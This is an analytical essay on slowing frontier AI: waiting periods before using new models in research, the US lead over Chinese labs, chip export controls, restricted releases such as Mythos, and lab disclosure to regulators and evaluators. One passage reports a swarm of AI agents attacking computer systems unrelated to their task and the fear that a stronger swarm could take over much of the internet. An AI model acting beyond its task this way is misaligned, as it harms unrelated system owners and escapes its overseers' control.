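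Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The forecasts below assume that a waiting period applies to every improvement from the start of 2027, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

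| Measure | Delay to AI that matches top AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

Lifland treats the 60-to-90-day proposal as a single case, giving about two months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. For the second milestone, the table uses 3.5 months for 60 days and 5 months for 90 days.

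A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it recurs. Each model starts helping with research later, so the next one arrives later too, and the delays add up. The total delay stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation, and the forecasts have wide uncertainty ranges.

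In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By these forecasts, even the 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, much less than Amodei had hoped for.

The best argument for the training delay is that it could help prevent theft. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, which eliminates the adaptation buffer. If six weeks of security work lowered the chance of theft by 5 percentage points, and the buffer were four months long, the work would save about six days of buffer on average, at least twice the two to three days in the forecast. The 5 points are a guess, but a forecast of when AI becomes dangerous leaves this benefit out entirely.

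While it waited, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, planned to move over 100 more, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei thinks researchers can learn more from extra time now than they could in 2023, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. His main example is a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

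Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, among the risks of buying its shares. That makes the announcement less new but easier to believe, since a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences.

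### Would China overtake?

Amodei rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Whether that would happen depends on how much followers rely on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy training materials more cheaply a few months after American labs did. If American labs slow down, Chinese developers lose some of that help.

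The article relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lag close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If an American slowdown halved the labs' computing power, their lead would shrink by about three months, and they would still be ahead.

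That arithmetic assumes that Chinese labs get no more out of each chip than American ones. ChinaTalk accepts that evidence on distillation is also scarce. DeepSeek improved R1-Zero's mathematics mostly by checking its answers against known solutions, which a Chinese lab could keep doing if American labs stopped advancing.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's argument doesn't remove this problem, because even if American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs could still learn from the models already on sale and would probably reach today's frontier in a year or so. But if the argument is right, the United States could regulate its labs, and lose a few months of progress, without waiting for China to agree.

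### Who gets a dangerous model first?

A company can also finish a model and limit who may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In the hospital example, the security companies would start work before attackers got access.

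Firms in other fields have to rely on those companies. A regional bank or a water utility would probably have to defend its systems with only Fable and whatever fixes its suppliers produce. Organisations in China can't officially use either model, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. Britain and the United States have institutes that test frontier models, while most governments depend on what the labs choose to publish or share.

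People without access to Mythos could get a model nearly as good at hacking about two weeks after Anthropic announced it, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, which anyone could run from July, was much weaker at hacking. Neither release was necessarily a response to Mythos. But when one company restricts its model, the protection lasts only until a competitor sells an equally capable one, so restricting access works much better if all the leading labs do it.

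In the United States, Mythos also increased interest in government review of new models before release. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepted that some review is probably necessary but warned that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority was unlikely to make anyone safer. It also objected that reviewing releases misses models that companies use only internally, which may pose some of the most serious risks.

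If all the American labs delayed releasing models for longer, followers would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month hold. If Chinese labs gain about six months from following American ones, they would lose roughly that much, and the balance between the countries might hardly change. The public would get new models later, but defenders with early access would have six more months.

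### What can chip controls do?

Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, which moves with the best models, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Export controls on chips suit a frontier target, since training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. They can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner writes that within a couple of years, a gaming computer can often do what once needed a world-class cluster.

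Chip controls can still delay large developers in gaining a particular ability. If the computing power needed for that ability falls by three quarters each year, a developer that loses half of its computing power needs about six more months to gain it, or less if its computing budget is growing.

Chinese labs had used Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. An American rule closed this gap in the controls on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown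 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Less frequent releases would lengthen the buffer even if each model were as good as before. If a developer publishes a model every six months, and each one is four months behind the leaders at release, its lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If it publishes once a year, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. A new American ability would therefore take about three months longer, on average, to reach everyone through that developer's models. Other Chinese labs' releases would fill some of the gap, unless the rule slows them as well. With fewer chips, each model would probably also be worse.

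Others doubt that denying chips will help for long. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) argued that controls can't keep up with a technology that is easy to copy, and proposed AI that watches networks for attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that whether adversaries get chips matters less than whether defenders can harden the systems in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear controls, which had enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, have taken treaties, inspections and sometimes military confrontation.

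Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck too, but only for training and running large models. Chip controls are therefore a reasonable way to delay a Chinese frontier model by some months, but a poor way to stop a criminal from using last year's model. They work well with the critics' proposals because the delay gives more time for hardening.

### Should labs guard their secrets or publish more?

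In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that America's labs should protect their key algorithms and model weights as national defence secrets, because otherwise China would steal them and America would lose the lead he thought would matter most. The lag between leaders and followers also supports his argument, because it gives time to prepare and every stolen method shortens it.

But if a lab keeps everything secret, nobody outside can prepare, because lawmakers and the public would learn what its AI can do only when it goes on sale, or later. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) calls for giving the government and the public a better view of how labs use AI to automate research, and also for extending the American lead over China. These goals are compatible because a lab can say what its model can do without explaining how to build it.

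California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new frontier models when they release them. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Quarterly summaries could leave state officials no more than about three months behind the labs, which is close to the 2.5-month lead that Buck Shlegeris thinks lab employees have over well-informed outsiders. The public sees less, because the summaries go to the state.

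How useful the reports are depends on the companies that write them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and has a separate safety policy, and he worries that a less scrupulous company could easily satisfy the law without revealing much. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, have proposed a national version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require similar reports and create an emergency power to shut systems down. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz objects that if the federal official in charge lost interest, nobody else could step in.

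Independent evaluators can see more than any report contains. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, an arrangement Amodei compares to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy, whereas a bank can't ask its examiner to leave. Critics therefore question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

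METR's autumn report was the first big test, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. One sceptic of a rapid AI takeoff wrote that the report "is missing too much" to settle the argument. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is far more worried, agreed that the debate needs much more concrete evidence. A lawmaker deciding how urgent the problem is can read METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it.

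Disclosing only what a model can do can still speed up other labs. Cottier's study of GPT-3 suggests that learning how well it worked sped up DeepMind and Google by about six months, though the uncertainty was large. Disclosing that a model can hack probably speeds up other labs only a little, since they all know that AI can do it, and hospitals gain a lot from an early warning.

What AI can do is hardest to separate from how to build it for research that AI speeds up. To judge whether Anthropic's pace will keep rising, a government needs to know why it is rising, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. Giving the evidence privately to an official body with the power to demand it would help more than another redacted report, but legislators and the public would have to trust that body without seeing the evidence.
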